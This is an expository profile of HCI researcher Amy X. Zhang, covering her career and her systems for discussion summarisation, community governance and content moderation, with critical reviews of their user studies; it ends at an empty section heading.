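# Amy X. Zhang: Career and Research from MIT CSAIL to the University of Washington

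## Education, appointments, collaborators and awards

Amy X. Zhang is an associate professor in the Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering at the University of Washington in Seattle, where she heads the Social Futures Lab. She works in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computer systems. Within HCI, she works mainly on social computing, which deals with systems people use to interact with each other, such as forums, chat and social media. More than half of her papers have appeared at CHI, the largest HCI conference, or CSCW, the main conference for social computing.

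Much of this research concerns content moderation, the work of deciding which posts to remove, hide, label or leave up, and carrying out those decisions. On large platforms, a single company does this for millions of people. "A big problem to me is the centralization of power," Zhang said in an interview quoted in the Allen School's *‘The architects of our digital spaces’* (2023). She added that central control raises questions about accountability and about how well moderation fits particular communities and cultures. In response, she has built tools that let users and communities with little time or money make these decisions themselves. Since 2023, she has extended this approach to the rules that govern AI models.

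### Education and appointments

Zhang studied computer science at Rutgers University in New Jersey from 2007 to 2011. Her undergraduate thesis, advised by Mor Naaman, analysed Twitter activity over time. Her first published paper, written with Naaman and two others in 2012, used tweets to trace the daily routines of cities. After Rutgers, she studied at Cambridge on a Gates scholarship, completing an MPhil in advanced computer science with distinction in 2012. Her college was Trinity, according to Gates Cambridge's profile *Amy Zhang*. Her MPhil thesis, advised by Cecilia Mascolo, used location-based social media to define and characterise urban neighbourhoods.

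Both theses used social media as data about city life. After two years as a software engineer at NewsCred, a content company in New York, Zhang entered the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2014, where she began designing social media systems. She took her PhD in 2019 under David Karger, with a thesis on tools that let people organise and summarise their own online discussions. Mark Ackerman, Arvind Satyanarayan and Ethan Zuckerman were also on her committee. She has continued to publish with Karger and Ackerman, and the three wrote a 2024 paper with Michael Bernstein of Stanford mapping the design space of social media systems.

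In the summer of 2014, Zhang interned at Microsoft Research with Scott Counts, and the two later published studies of how social media posts relate to policy on same-sex marriage and abortion. She interned at Google Research in the summers of 2015 and 2016. In the summer of 2017, she interned at Microsoft's FUSE Labs, where her mentor, Justin Cranshaw, became her co-author on a system for making sense of group chat.

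During the last year of her doctorate, 2018–2019, Zhang was a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society. She joined a semester-long project there on the ethics and governance of AI, for which she interviewed and surveyed municipal leaders. That year she also supervised Jenny Fan, a master's student in design engineering at Harvard, whose thesis proposed digital juries, small panels of ordinary users who deliberate or vote on moderation cases. Zhang has continued to study who should make such decisions and by what procedure.

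Zhang was a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford in 2019–2020. Michael Bernstein lists her among his former postdocs, and the two of them worked with the undergraduate Grant Hugh to build PolicyKit, software that lets an online community write and run its own rules. She started at the University of Washington as an assistant professor in September 2020, and says she was promoted to associate professor with tenure in August 2025. At Washington she has also held an adjunct post in Human Centered Design & Engineering and joined the Center for an Informed Public, where researchers study misinformation.

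### The Social Futures Lab

The Social Futures Lab describes its purpose as "reimagining social and collaborative systems to empower people and improve society". The abstract of a talk Zhang gave at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy sets out a more specific programme, which applies lessons from offline government at three scales. For individuals, the lab designs moderation and feed controls that a layperson can understand. For communities, it builds tools for writing and carrying out their own governance. For populations too large to meet or deliberate as one body, it works on decision procedures that give consistent results and that people accept as legitimate.

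Zhang's 2024 curriculum vitae lists seven doctoral students. Four have a second adviser, which connects the lab to other parts of the university. Zhang advises Kevin Feng with David McDonald, Galen Weld with Tim Althoff, Alicia Guo with Jeffrey Heer, and Teanna Barrett with Leilani Battle. She is the sole adviser of Ruotong Wang, Leijie Wang and Jina Yoon. Barrett first came to the lab as a summer intern from Howard University in 2022, was first author of a study on the subjectivity of skin tone labels in image datasets, and returned as a PhD student two years later.

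The CHI 2026 author lists from DUB, the university's group of HCI and design researchers, provide more recent evidence of membership. They list Feng and Leijie Wang with Washington affiliations on papers with Zhang, and Guo with a joint affiliation with the software company Autodesk. DUB's 2025 list places Ruotong Wang, Yoon and the postdoc Xinyi Zhou at the university. The lists for both years also show that Zhang worked steadily with Kenneth Holstein, Haiyi Zhu and Tzu-Sheng Kuo at Carnegie Mellon University.

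Shagun Jhaver, the lab's first postdoc (2020–2021), is now a professor at Rutgers, where he runs the Social Computing Lab. He and Zhang still write together on personal moderation, meaning settings that filter content only for the user who chooses them. Zhang and Seth Frey of the University of California, Davis, jointly supervised Nicholas Vincent as a postdoc in 2023. Vincent became a professor at Simon Fraser University in Canada. Quan Ze "Jim" Chen finished his doctorate with Zhang in 2022 on uncertainty in the judgements of crowds. According to his University of Washington page, he was also a postdoc there under Zhang and the security researcher Franziska Roesner, building tools for responding to misinformation. He later went to the AI & Democracy Foundation.

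Cheong, who earned a PhD in law at the University of Washington, was a researcher in Zhang's lab and worked with her on how language models should answer requests for legal advice. Cheong moved to Princeton as a postdoc in October 2024.

### Work with companies, institutes and standards groups

Since 2021, Zhang has also been a visiting researcher at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit in Seattle that is separate from the Allen School. She works with its Semantic Scholar team, which runs a search engine for scientific papers. Most of her work there is on tools for reading and reviewing the literature, and her regular co-authors are Joseph Chee Chang, Jonathan Bragg and Daniel Weld. The same group later built Cocoa, a system in which a researcher and an AI agent plan and carry out a task together.

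Two other roles are closer to her research on rules and credibility. As research director of the Metagovernance Project since 2020, she has helped lead a community of researchers and practitioners who experiment with online governance. Grant for the Web, One Project and the Luce Foundation have funded its work on governance standards. In 2017 she was also a founding member of the Credibility Coalition, which supports research on signs that a news article is credible. Zhang led its first research project, a 2018 study that defined such indicators and had people annotate articles with them. The coalition's funders have included the Google News Initiative and the Facebook Journalism Project, so companies whose products spread these articles have paid for some of this research.

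In 2021–2022 Zhang sat on the academic advisory board of Birdwatch, a Twitter programme in which users write notes on misleading posts, now run by X as Community Notes. When she won a Sloan fellowship, the Allen School reported that Facebook had invited her to comment on Community Review, its own programme for having ordinary users assess content. Both programmes give users a part in moderation decisions, but the company still designs the procedure and can change it.

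### The experiment on media provenance

Since 2021 Zhang has been an invited member of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which writes a technical standard for recording where an image or video came from. Editing software that follows the standard adds a cryptographically signed entry to the file's metadata whenever someone creates or changes the file. A social media site can then show these entries to anyone who clicks an icon on the picture.

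Nobody knew how ordinary viewers would interpret such a provenance chain, so Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) recruited 690 people in the United States and the United Kingdom for *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* and kept 595 valid responses. Zhang was the senior author, and three of her coauthors worked at Adobe and the BBC, which both backed the standard.

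Each participant viewed a mock Twitter feed of nine images and videos, most from the archive of the fact-checking site Snopes. They rated on five-point scales how much they trusted each item to give reliable information and how much they agreed with a claim attached to it. They then rated the same nine items in a feed with provenance icons. About half of the participants saw only normal icons, while the rest also saw two kinds of warning. An "incomplete" label means the provenance chain has a gap, for instance because someone edited the file in software that does not follow the standard. An "invalid" label means someone has tampered with the chain.

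When an image combined several sources to deceive, the information lowered trust by 0.65 to 0.75 points and agreement with the false claim by 0.82 to 0.92 points. Trust in truthful items with an intact chain rose by only 0.19 points in feeds that also contained warnings, and did not change significantly in feeds where every icon looked normal. Feng's summary for the Allen School, that trust in truthful media increased, therefore holds only for part of the data.

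Warnings on truthful media reduced trust. An incomplete label lowered it by 0.53 points and an invalid one by 1.14, and in both cases participants' judgements of the claim became less accurate. The figure for incomplete labels comes from a single news article, so its exact size should not be generalized to other content. The direction of the effect is better supported, because participants who saw that article with the incomplete label lost about half a point more trust than those who saw it with a normal icon. This comparison also avoids a weakness of the before-and-after design, in which everyone rated the plain feed first and might have changed their ratings on a second look anyway.

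Feng and colleagues attributed the result to participants confusing the credibility of the record with the credibility of the picture. A deceptive montage can have a perfect chain if its maker used compliant software at every step, and an untouched news photograph can have a broken one. Participants did not notice this problem. They rated their understanding of the interface at 4.11 out of 5, and many asked for red and green icons that would show them at a glance what to trust. The researchers advised against such icons and suggested that early versions might avoid colour altogether. They also noted that a malicious user could deliberately break an honest image's chain to make others doubt it. Changing the feature's name or the icon's design made no significant difference.

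According to the Allen School, the study's findings informed the design of Content Credentials, the production version of the C2PA standard, and that design reflects Zhang's distinction between giving viewers information and telling them what to conclude.

### Awards and funding

MIT gave Zhang's dissertation the George M. Sprowls Award for the best PhD thesis in computer science in 2020. She wrote it with the support of fellowships from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Google. In 2021, her first full year at Washington, she received a Google Research Scholar Award and a Belfer fellowship from the Anti-Defamation League, a civil-rights organisation. She and Jhaver later wrote a report for the League on tools against the harassment of content creators. In March 2023, she received an NSF CAREER grant, the foundation's main award for junior faculty.

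In February 2025, Zhang was one of three people at the University of Washington to receive a Sloan Research Fellowship, which goes to early-career scientists across many fields. She said it would support redesigning social and collaborative systems to give users more agency. The Allen School added that she planned to ask how offline institutions could help in rethinking AI governance. Her lab had already received money for that line of work through a student, Kevin Feng, whose Knight First Amendment Institute profile lists a 2023 grant from OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme.

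Four of Zhang's papers had won best-paper awards at CHI or CSCW by 2024.

| Year and conference | Paper | Co-authors include | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, CSCW | *Making Sense of Group Chat through Collaborative Tagging and Summarization* | Justin Cranshaw | Members of a chat tag and summarise it for others |
| 2020, CSCW | *CommunityClick* | Mahmood Jasim, Narges Mahyar | Gathering feedback at town-hall meetings from a wider range of attendees |
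| 2023, CHI | *CiteSee* | Joseph Chee Chang, Daniel Weld | Showing readers how the citations in a paper relate to their own past reading |
| 2024, CHI | *Mitigating Barriers to Public Social Interaction with Meronymous Communication* | Nouran Soliman, David Karger | Posting under a partial identity that reveals only chosen facts about the author |

Zhang was first author of only the group-chat paper. *CiteSee* and the paper on partial identity came out of her work at AI2. The partial identity paper's first author, Soliman, was an MIT student interning there.

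## Doctoral work on tools for organising online discussion

In *Systems for Collective Human Curation of Online Discussion*, Zhang (2019) argued that participants should have the tools to manage overlong or abusive discussion themselves. Platforms usually rely on automatic filters and teams of moderators for this work. She began by pointing out how little discussion software had changed. Researchers were designing systems against information overload on bulletin boards in 1985, and the term "email overload" dates from 1996, yet both problems persisted. Meanwhile, companies competed on tools for writing and spreading posts but gave ordinary users little more than votes and flags for organising them.

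Zhang contrasts this with Wikipedia and the programmers' site Stack Overflow, where contributors can rewrite each other's text and gain editorial powers as their standing grows. She calls this wider work "curation", which includes summarising, labelling and directing messages as well as removing bad ones. Participants know the context that central moderators often miss, but they need time to do the work and may have a stake in the outcome.

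The thesis presents four systems built on this idea. Karger, her supervisor, co-wrote the papers on two of them, Wikum and Squadbox. He said in MIT News' *System provides readers with detailed summaries of online discussions* (2017) that, amid the enthusiasm for machine learning, people could still be "excellent processors of information if they are given the right tools".

### Wikum: summaries of summaries

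Wikum, a blend of "wiki" and "forum", is for long threads that have already finished. A user pastes in the address of a discussion, and the software imports the comments and displays them as a tree of replies. Someone picks a comment with a handful of replies and writes a short summary that replaces them on the screen, with the originals one click away. Other people do the same elsewhere in the thread. Users then group the summaries and summarise each group, repeating this until one summary covers everything. Zhang, Verou and Karger called this recursive summarisation in *Wikum* (2017).

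The software caps each summary at 250 words or half the length of the text it covers, whichever is shorter. It highlights sentences that an algorithm rates as important, but editors have to write the summary themselves, because the researchers feared that one-click copying would produce poor summaries. Editors can also cite or quote the comment behind each point.

Suppose residents post 12 comments, 1,200 words in all, about closing a street to cars at weekends. Five comments (500 words) concern deliveries, four (400 words) children's safety and three (300 words) a bus detour. Three residents each summarise one topic in a fifth of its length, using 100, 80 and 60 words. A fourth resident condenses those summaries into 48 words that cover the whole thread. A newcomer can read the 48 words, open the summary on deliveries and, if something there looks wrong, open the five comments beneath it.

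The extra layer adds relatively little work. Editors in this example read 1,440 words and write 288. More generally, Zhang and colleagues reasoned that if every summary is a fifth as long as its source, editors shorten the remaining text by 4*w*/5 words each time they read *w* words. A thread of *W* words cannot shrink by more than *W* words in total, so editors read at most 5*W*/4 words and write at most *W*/4, however many layers they build.

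For the first evaluation, the researchers cut three popular discussions to 7,000 to 8,000 words each: comments on a magazine article about women and work, a university department's argument over a political event, and a Reddit thread explaining a scientific discovery. Twenty paid participants formed three groups. Each group summarised one discussion in Wikum and another in a shared Google document, with members working one after another for 20 minutes on each. The goal was a 250-word summary. The groups finished all three summaries in Wikum, after 120, 120 and 160 minutes of work, but none in Google Docs. They reduced the text by 51.9 words a minute in Wikum and 36.3 in Google Docs, which MIT News rounded to "40 percent faster".

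The Google documents stalled because people did not like to change each other's work. Twelve of the 20 only added to a summary that soon exceeded the length limit, and later editors spent almost all their time reading. Wikum let people build on an earlier summary without deleting it. However, Wikum also enforced the length limit in software, while the Google documents only had an instruction, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from the layers.

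Thirteen other people then read all three discussions, spending up to ten minutes on each. They read one in Wikum, one in a Google document with the earlier participants' summaries, and one in a document with no summaries. After each discussion, they picked the points they remembered from a list of 12, six of which were genuine.

| Version | Chosen points that were genuine | Genuine points chosen | Rating of the experience (0–6) |
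|---|---|---|---|
| Wikum | 90% | 67% | 4.2 |
| Google document with summaries | 88% | 63% | 3.6 |
| Google document without summaries | 81% | 58% | 2.5 |

None of the differences in memory was statistically significant. Readers rated both versions with summaries significantly higher than the one without, but the difference between Wikum and the summarised document could be due to chance. MIT News nevertheless reported that Wikum users read "much faster" and remembered points more accurately. The paper gives no average reading time, only the observation that many people who kept to the summaries stopped early.

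Zhang later took Wikum to Wikipedia, where volunteers already summarise long debates. In a "request for comment", editors discuss a disputed question, and an experienced editor, the closer, may then read the discussion and write up the outcome. Closers told her that a large case could take four or five hours, and nearly a third of these requests were never resolved. Eight frequent closers tried Wikum, without pay, on open cases of 45 to 202 comments. Some spread the work over up to four days, although closers had said they preferred a single sitting because they otherwise forgot what they had read. The five who completed a survey gave Wikum an average of 4.0 out of 5 for reducing mental effort.

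Other answers from the closers count against the thesis's argument. Those Zhang asked all opposed letting participants in a heated debate summarise it, because they expected each side to slant the result. None wanted to publish the finished tree, because its blunt working notes about who had argued badly could start a new quarrel. Only two of the eight worked on a case together, and the one who had done most of the summarising left the final statement to the other after forming an opinion on the question. The trial therefore supports only the narrower claim that Wikum helped experienced volunteers with work they were already doing, mostly alone.

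The original Wikum could not take in new comments. In *A System for Interleaving Discussion and Summarization in Online Collaboration*, Tian, Zhang and Karger (2021) tested a successor, Wikum+, in which people discuss and summarise at the same time. Groups of six wrote one proposal in Wikum+ and another using a messaging platform and Google Docs, and Wikum+ helped them stay organised. In larger groups, it included more of the participants and led to a more comprehensive document.

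### Tilda: notes inside a group chat

A similar backlog builds up in group chat, but faster. Zhang interviewed 15 regular users, of whom 14 kept their chat program open all day and 13 still fell behind. Most caught up by scrolling. She showed them four mock-up summaries of the same conversation, and 14 preferred the one that labelled excerpts as questions, answers and so on. Only three liked a summary in ordinary prose, which the others found hard to skim.

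Tilda, which Zhang built with Cranshaw, lets people add such labels while they talk in Slack, a workplace chat program. Members can type a command to insert a note, or put an emoji on an existing message to mark it as a question, answer, idea, decision or task. They can also link an answer to its question and assign a task to a colleague. When the conversation ends, or after 20 minutes of silence, Tilda gathers the marked items into a summary. Every line links to its place in the chat, and a team can send the summaries to a separate channel for anyone who was away.

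In the first test, 18 freelancers in groups of three used chat to plan a road trip and to invent a television series. All six people who tried both Tilda and a shared Google document found Tilda better for keeping track of the discussion. Participants also rated Tilda more mentally demanding than chat alone (3.83 against 2.83 out of 5). Zhang then asked 82 online workers seven questions about the resulting conversations. Those with Tilda summaries felt less rushed than those with Google documents (2.08 against 3.04 out of 5), but they were no faster and no more accurate. Readers averaged 5.8 or 5.9 correct answers whether they had Tilda, a Google document or the chat log alone.

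Four real teams, with 16 people in total, then used Tilda for a working week and added 425 items to their summaries. Eight people used the summaries to catch up and rated the experience 4.4 out of 5. In two teams, managers added more items than other members. In a third, the manager complained that staff marked too much and left him to review unimportant notes.

Zhang paid each participant $100 and required at least three notes or tags a day, so the trial is weak evidence of what people would do unprompted. Almost everyone exceeded the minimum, and three teams chose to keep Tilda for one to three extra days. But activity declined after about six days, and six people complained that Tilda's own messages took up too much of the channel. Because of this problem, Zhang decided against a longer trial. She ran no long-term field study of any of the four systems.

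### Murmur: control over who receives a message

Murmur applies the same approach to mailing lists. Zhang interviewed 20 members of two lists, one for a student dormitory and one for a research laboratory, and analysed 415 survey responses from those and 28 other lists. Most people wanted more discussion, but many held back from posting for fear of spamming everyone else. How people handled their own mail affected what they thought was acceptable. Those who automatically filtered list messages into a separate folder minded missing some of them less, and some assumed that anyone bothered by the volume did the same. People who received everything in their main inbox were warier of adding to the volume.

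In Murmur, both recipients and senders can adjust delivery. A recipient might block everything by default, follow the tag "housing" and mute one housing thread. Murmur applies the most specific setting, so the recipient would get every housing thread except that one. A sender can exclude particular people or choose "slow mail", which gradually reaches more of the list as time passes or as readers vote for it.

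Murmur requires little unpaid work, since members mostly set rules for themselves. The drawback is that two people on the same list may no longer see the same conversation, and Zhang acknowledges that such personal control can reduce the common ground people need to work together. Someone whom a sender has left out may also find out from the list's archive. By 2019 several lists had used Murmur for years, which is better evidence of lasting use than exists for Tilda. But Zhang had not formally studied its effects, so she could not say whether reluctant members had started to post.

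### Squadbox: friends who screen email

*Squadbox* (2018), a paper by Kaitlin Mahar, Zhang and Karger, presents a system for people who receive online abuse. Mahar developed the system as a master's student under Zhang's guidance. The researchers interviewed 18 people who had experienced online harassment, including journalists, scientists, activists and YouTube creators. Blocking did not stop harassers who kept opening new accounts, and word filters caught innocent messages too. Many interviewees had asked friends for help, and some had given a friend their password so that the friend could delete abuse before they saw it. Karger told MIT News that friends with shared access cannot tell which messages another moderator has already handled, a problem Squadbox addresses by giving them a common queue.

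Suppose a stranger writes to a journalist at her Squadbox address. The software first checks whether she has screening switched on, since harassment often comes in bursts and she may not always need it. If screening is off, the message goes straight to her. If it is on, Squadbox delivers the message at once only if the sender is on her list of approved contacts or is replying in a thread that her friends have already approved. It automatically rejects mail from anyone on her blocked list.

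This stranger is on neither list, so Squadbox holds the message and alerts the friend who was alerted least recently, unless that was within the past 24 hours. He reads the message on the Squadbox website, alongside the journalist's instructions and an automatic toxicity score. If he approves it, it arrives in her inbox. If he rejects it, he can add a label such as "insult" and a short summary. She has chosen in advance whether rejected messages reach her with a warning in the subject line, stay on the website or disappear.

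The friend's decision affects only the journalist, who gave him permission to make it. Zhang wants more platforms to offer arrangements like this, but concedes that they cannot deal with everything. If a harasser publishes someone's home address, hiding the post from the victim does not help, and the platform has to remove it for everyone.

The researchers kept people facing harassment out of the Squadbox trial because they feared that a lost email or a security flaw would hurt someone already under attack. They only demonstrated the system to five of their interviewees, who responded well. Five other people each recruited a friend and used Squadbox for four days on unwanted mail, mostly spam and advertisements. Friends reviewed 300 messages, between 22 and 139 for each recipient, and rejected 52.6% on average. Over the four days, recipients felt guiltier about asking for help, while their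 friends grew less confident in their own decisions. Both became less sure that messages would arrive on time.

Because the trial used spam, it could not test how reading real abuse would affect a friend. Some interviewees expected hatred to be easier to bear when it was aimed at someone else, and one suggested recruiting friends who did not share the identity under attack. Another interviewee's comments implied that such friends might not recognise the insult. Squadbox keeps the messages out of the friends' inboxes, and Zhang planned to obscure text and images until a friend chose to reveal them.

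Friends may also see private mail. The list of approved contacts keeps much of it from them, and concern about privacy fell among both recipients and friends during the trial. Senders have less protection, since they may not know that a third person will read their message. An automatic reply could disclose this, but some interviewees feared that it would encourage harassers to try to beat the filter or attack them on another platform.

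Many interviewees said they would gladly screen mail for a friend. A few YouTube creators and a public figure were more interested in paid moderators, because they considered their activity a business and did not want to exploit friends' free labour, but two of the creators said they could not afford it. Language models have since made this kind of work much cheaper. A model can summarise a long thread in seconds, and *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla and colleagues, 2025) described moderation in which a model applies a written policy directly, without the large labelled datasets that earlier filters needed. Someone still has to decide the policy, and Zhang's interviewees differed widely on what counted as harassment.

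## Tools for community rules and content moderation

Zhang objects to platforms' centralised power over what they promote as well as what they remove. She told UW News (2023) that platforms decide what goes to "the top of one feed for millions of people", and that online social life has become more uniform than life offline. In the abstract of her talk for Princeton CITP, she also asked whether everyone has to follow the same rules.

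Groups on Reddit, Slack or Discord have their own moderators, but the software gives groups little choice about how to govern themselves. Administrators and moderators hold powers that ordinary members lack. *Pika* (Wang, Vincent et al., 2023) traces this arrangement to early bulletin boards and mailing lists, where one technical administrator had to run the server. Commercial platforms removed that need but kept the arrangement as the default. A group that wants elections or juries instead has to run them by hand or find someone to write a bot.

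### PolicyKit: procedures written as code

PolicyKit, which Zhang built with Hugh and Bernstein in 2020, automates much of the work of carrying out community rules. A community writes each rule as a short program called a policy, which specifies the actions it covers and the procedure for approving them. The software connects to a platform such as Slack or Reddit, detects those actions and carries out the procedure.

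A Slack community can use PolicyKit to require that two out of three randomly chosen members approve any new name for its main channel. No administrator has to organise the vote or enforce the outcome. When an ordinary member tries to rename the channel, Slack notifies PolicyKit, which checks the action against the community's policies and finds that this one applies. PolicyKit then picks three members at random, sends them the proposal and counts their votes. Once two have approved, it renames the channel and can post a message announcing the result. If two vote against, it rejects the proposal.

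Policies can also govern changes to policies, so a community can require a vote before anyone edits its voting rules. Zhang, Hugh and Bernstein showed the system's range by programming a jury, a multistage caucus, a reputation system and a promotion procedure modelled on Wikipedia's.

Three years later, Wang and colleagues wrote that only a few communities were actively using PolicyKit. Writing a policy requires Python and a good knowledge of PolicyKit's documentation, so a community that adopts it may just transfer power from its administrators to its programmers. Members who cannot read code also cannot check whether a policy does what its author promised.

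### Pika: the same procedures in a web form

Leijie Wang, Vincent, Zhang and Julija Rukanskaitė designed Pika to remove this barrier. A user writing a policy chooses an action from a menu and narrows it down, for instance to attempts by ordinary members to rename one channel. The user then picks a procedure, such as a jury, a consensus vote or a ranked vote, and sets its details. The user can also add reminders for people who have not voted and decide what happens when the proposal passes or fails. Pika translates the completed form into PolicyKit code.

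Ten non-programmers with experience in community governance tested it after an 18-minute introduction. Nine managed to require a vote whenever someone invited a new member to a private channel. One person left before the second task, and seven of the remaining nine set up an election that members could start by typing a command.

 Those who succeeded took 7.5 minutes on average for the first policy and 8.6 for the election.

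Programmers who wrote the same policies in PolicyKit code took 19.9 and 21.6 minutes, which is the basis for the paper's claim that non-programmers using Pika were about 2.5 times faster. The averages leave out failed attempts, which biases the comparison toward Pika, but the researchers made coding easier by letting programmers copy an example and skip debugging. The same programmers took 3.6 and 4.4 minutes in Pika, about a fifth of their coding times, which is a cleaner comparison.

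The form still took effort to learn. Non-programmers rated its ease of use 2.80 out of 5, and many had trouble telling the software that the names typed after the election command were the candidates. Four of the ten spent half their time on the wording of messages to members, a part of governance that programmers often neglect. Another participant had never documented a rule because there was no way to enforce it.

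Participants proposed more than 25 policies of their own, and Pika's language could describe most of them. It could not handle rules about a lasting condition, such as holding an election once an administrator has been inactive for a month, because PolicyKit responds only to events. Wang and colleagues did not judge whether the policies were good, and they tested Pika only in the lab.

### MlsGov: rules for encrypted groups

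PolicyKit's server needs access to members' activity, so PolicyKit can't work on end-to-end encrypted services such as WhatsApp and Signal. Zhang told UW News that "nobody's moderating content" on these services, since the platform cannot read messages and users lack the tools. Namavari, Wang and colleagues, including Zhang, adapted PolicyKit's approach in *Private Hierarchical Governance for Encrypted Messaging* (2024) by moving the rules onto members' devices.

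Every device then has to agree on who the moderators are and which rules apply, even if messages arrive in a different order. Fixing the order of every message would make chatting slow, so the prototype, MlsGov, fixes the order only of changes to matters such as roles, rules and the group's name. It extends Messaging Layer Security, a standard for encrypted groups that already orders changes to the encryption keys.

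In the paper's main example, a member proposes banning profanity and the group votes for it. Someone who resents the ban sends her an abusive private message, which she reports to the moderator. Her report includes the sender's digital signature, so the moderator can verify that she did not make the message up. He removes the sender from the group and may also report the abuse to the platform, which can suspend the sender's account everywhere. Until he reports it, the platform does not learn who moderates the group, what its rules are or how anyone voted. This secrecy matters most to groups such as political activists, whose moderators may also be their leaders.

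The platform can still see who belongs to a group, and it might infer more from patterns in the encrypted traffic. MlsGov also relies on members to report abuse, so it offers no protection when everyone in the group takes part, as in a group that trades images of child sexual abuse.

### Digital juries and the question of legitimacy

In 2020, Fan and Zhang proposed digital juries, in which a small panel of users decides what happens to a disputed post, since a platform with millions of users cannot put each one to a general vote. The platform selects the jurors, briefs them, presents the case, has them reach a decision and then enforces it.

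Fan and Zhang recruited 82 people to judge cases in groups of six. In one version, jurors voted without seeing each other's opinions. In another, they discussed the case in a chatroom for at least four minutes before voting. For comparison, participants also saw the usual practice, in which the platform announces its decision and gives a reason. They rated juries higher on legitimacy, trust, equality, fairness and care, but not on efficacy, and 55% liked the usual practice least. They disagreed over whether a jury's verdict should bind the platform or only advise it.

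These people had served on a jury themselves. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, including Zhang and Bernstein, studied bystanders instead in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022). They showed 93 American Facebook users four moderation decisions each, with a short description attributing each decision to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. The researchers randomly assigned both the description and the decision to remove the post or leave it up, and participants learned only afterwards that these were made up. For each decision, participants answered five questions on topics including trust, fairness and whether Facebook should keep using the process. The answers added up to a legitimacy score with a range of 20 points.

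Expert panels scored highest, 1.81 points above algorithms and 1.68 above juries. Their lead of 1.02 points over contractors was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences among contractors, algorithms and juries. At the end, participants compared all four processes directly:

| Process | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
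| Contractor | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Digital jury | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |

Half of the participants considered the algorithm the most impartial, but a third trusted it least, often because they thought it would miss the nuances of human language. With juries, participants worried most that members would impose their own views. Many also thought random selection was not enough and wanted some form of vetting.

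The Allen School says Zhang found that juries were perceived as more procedurally just than algorithms and contract workers, with expert panels highest of all. The 2022 paper supports only the claim about expert panels, and even their advantage over contractors is unclear. Juries scored 0.13 points above algorithms and 0.66 below contractors, differences that chance could easily produce. The university seems to have merged this experiment with the 2020 study, in which juries did outperform the usual practice. The 2022 result does not prove that the processes are equal, because with standard errors of about 0.6 points, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of roughly 1.5 points or more.

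Whether people agreed with a decision affected the legitimacy score far more than who made it. Agreement moved the score by up to 7.4 points, about four times the largest gap between two processes. The effect was about the same for all four processes, including the expert panel, although a legitimate institution should be able to make unpopular decisions without losing its standing. The researchers deliberately chose nine posts that divided opinion, so the result applies to contentious cases and not to everyday spam.

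Because experts could never review every disputed post on Facebook, Pan and colleagues suggested that experts draft the guidelines, hear appeals in the most controversial cases or join juries to guide the discussion. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (2025), Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, again including Zhang, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,000 Americans. Respondents generally preferred experts to ordinary users, but they saw a large, well-informed and politically balanced jury that discussed its cases as nearly as legitimate as an expert panel.

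Such a jury would take a lot of people's time. According to the Allen School, Zhang's team found that people who respond to misinformation online, often as volunteers, may spend considerable time and emotional labour without knowing whether they make a difference. Jurors would at least see a verdict, but the platform would be asking unpaid users to read material that it now pays contractors to review.

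### From word filters to personal classifiers

FilterBuddy, which Jhaver, Chen, Zhang and a colleague presented in 2022, helps video creators set their own filters to moderate comments on their channels. They can write a list of words to catch or start from an existing one, then see which comments each filter catches over time. Zhang told UW News that she wanted people who face harassment to be able to share their word lists with each other, so that new targets would not have to start from scratch.

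Word filters are easy to understand but crude. Some creators feared that automatic tools would remove legitimate comments and damage their reputation. Social media users had similar concerns in a study that Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues presented at CSCW in 2023. The 24 participants tried mock-ups of personal moderation settings, including word filters, toxicity sliders and on-off switches. They welcomed the control, but choosing the settings took work, and they worried about missing posts they would have wanted to see.

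A language model can apply a description such as "comments that push conspiracy theories" without a list of words. But people often cannot describe what they want until they see examples. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025), which appeared at CHI 2026, addressed this problem with a loop in which the user and the model revise the instructions together.

The user begins with a rough description or a single example. The model classifies each comment five times, and Promptimizer takes the majority result. If the five results differ, the description is probably ambiguous, so Promptimizer selects 20 such comments for the user to label. It uses the labels to write a fuller prompt with a general description, separate criteria for what to catch and what to leave alone, and four examples.

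Once the filter is running, the user marks its mistakes. The user can then either pick one important mistake and correct the model's explanation of why it happened, or review a pattern that Promptimizer has found across several mistakes. In both cases, the model proposes small changes, each adding or editing one criterion. Promptimizer tests them on the comments the user has already labelled and presents the best ones. The user chooses a change and repeats the process with the next mistake.

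In the lab test, 16 social media users, most of them graduate students, built filters for political hate speech or for comments about food culture. They revised their filters three times with Promptimizer and compared the results with those of a fully automatic method. All 16 preferred Promptimizer, which gave them more control and a prompt they could understand, although they found it mentally demanding. They also thought it had improved their filters more, but a test on 100 comments showed no real difference in accuracy. About 72% of the comments that the Promptimizer filters caught were ones the user wanted caught, against 73% for the automatic method. Both methods caught only 60% of the comments they should have.

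Wang and colleagues then built the loop into Puffin, a tool for managing YouTube comments. Ten creators, with audiences ranging from under 500 subscribers to over a million, used it for three weeks. The creators made 41 filters, 23 for moderation and 18 for finding comments they wanted to read, such as ideas for new videos. One creator who covers natural disasters set up a filter to catch conspiracy theories, which YouTube's built-in tools did not single out.

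Six of the ten creators were interested in continuing to use Puffin. Most of the others received so few comments that they could read them all. Creators received $100 each and had to make a new filter every week and revise their filters at least three times, so the study cannot show how much maintenance people would do unprompted. Puffin used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models may classify comments more accurately. A better model alone would not solve another problem that creators noticed. Puffin processed only the text of each comment, so it could not tell whether a remark was relevant to the video, and it mistook insults between two viewers for attacks on the creator.

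Like Squadbox, even a perfect personal filter leaves harmful posts in place elsewhere, so someone still has to decide what to do about some content on behalf of other people. Wang and colleagues suggest that groups could use the same loop, with members discussing the instructions and reviewing each proposed change together.

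## Community rules for AI models and user control of agents

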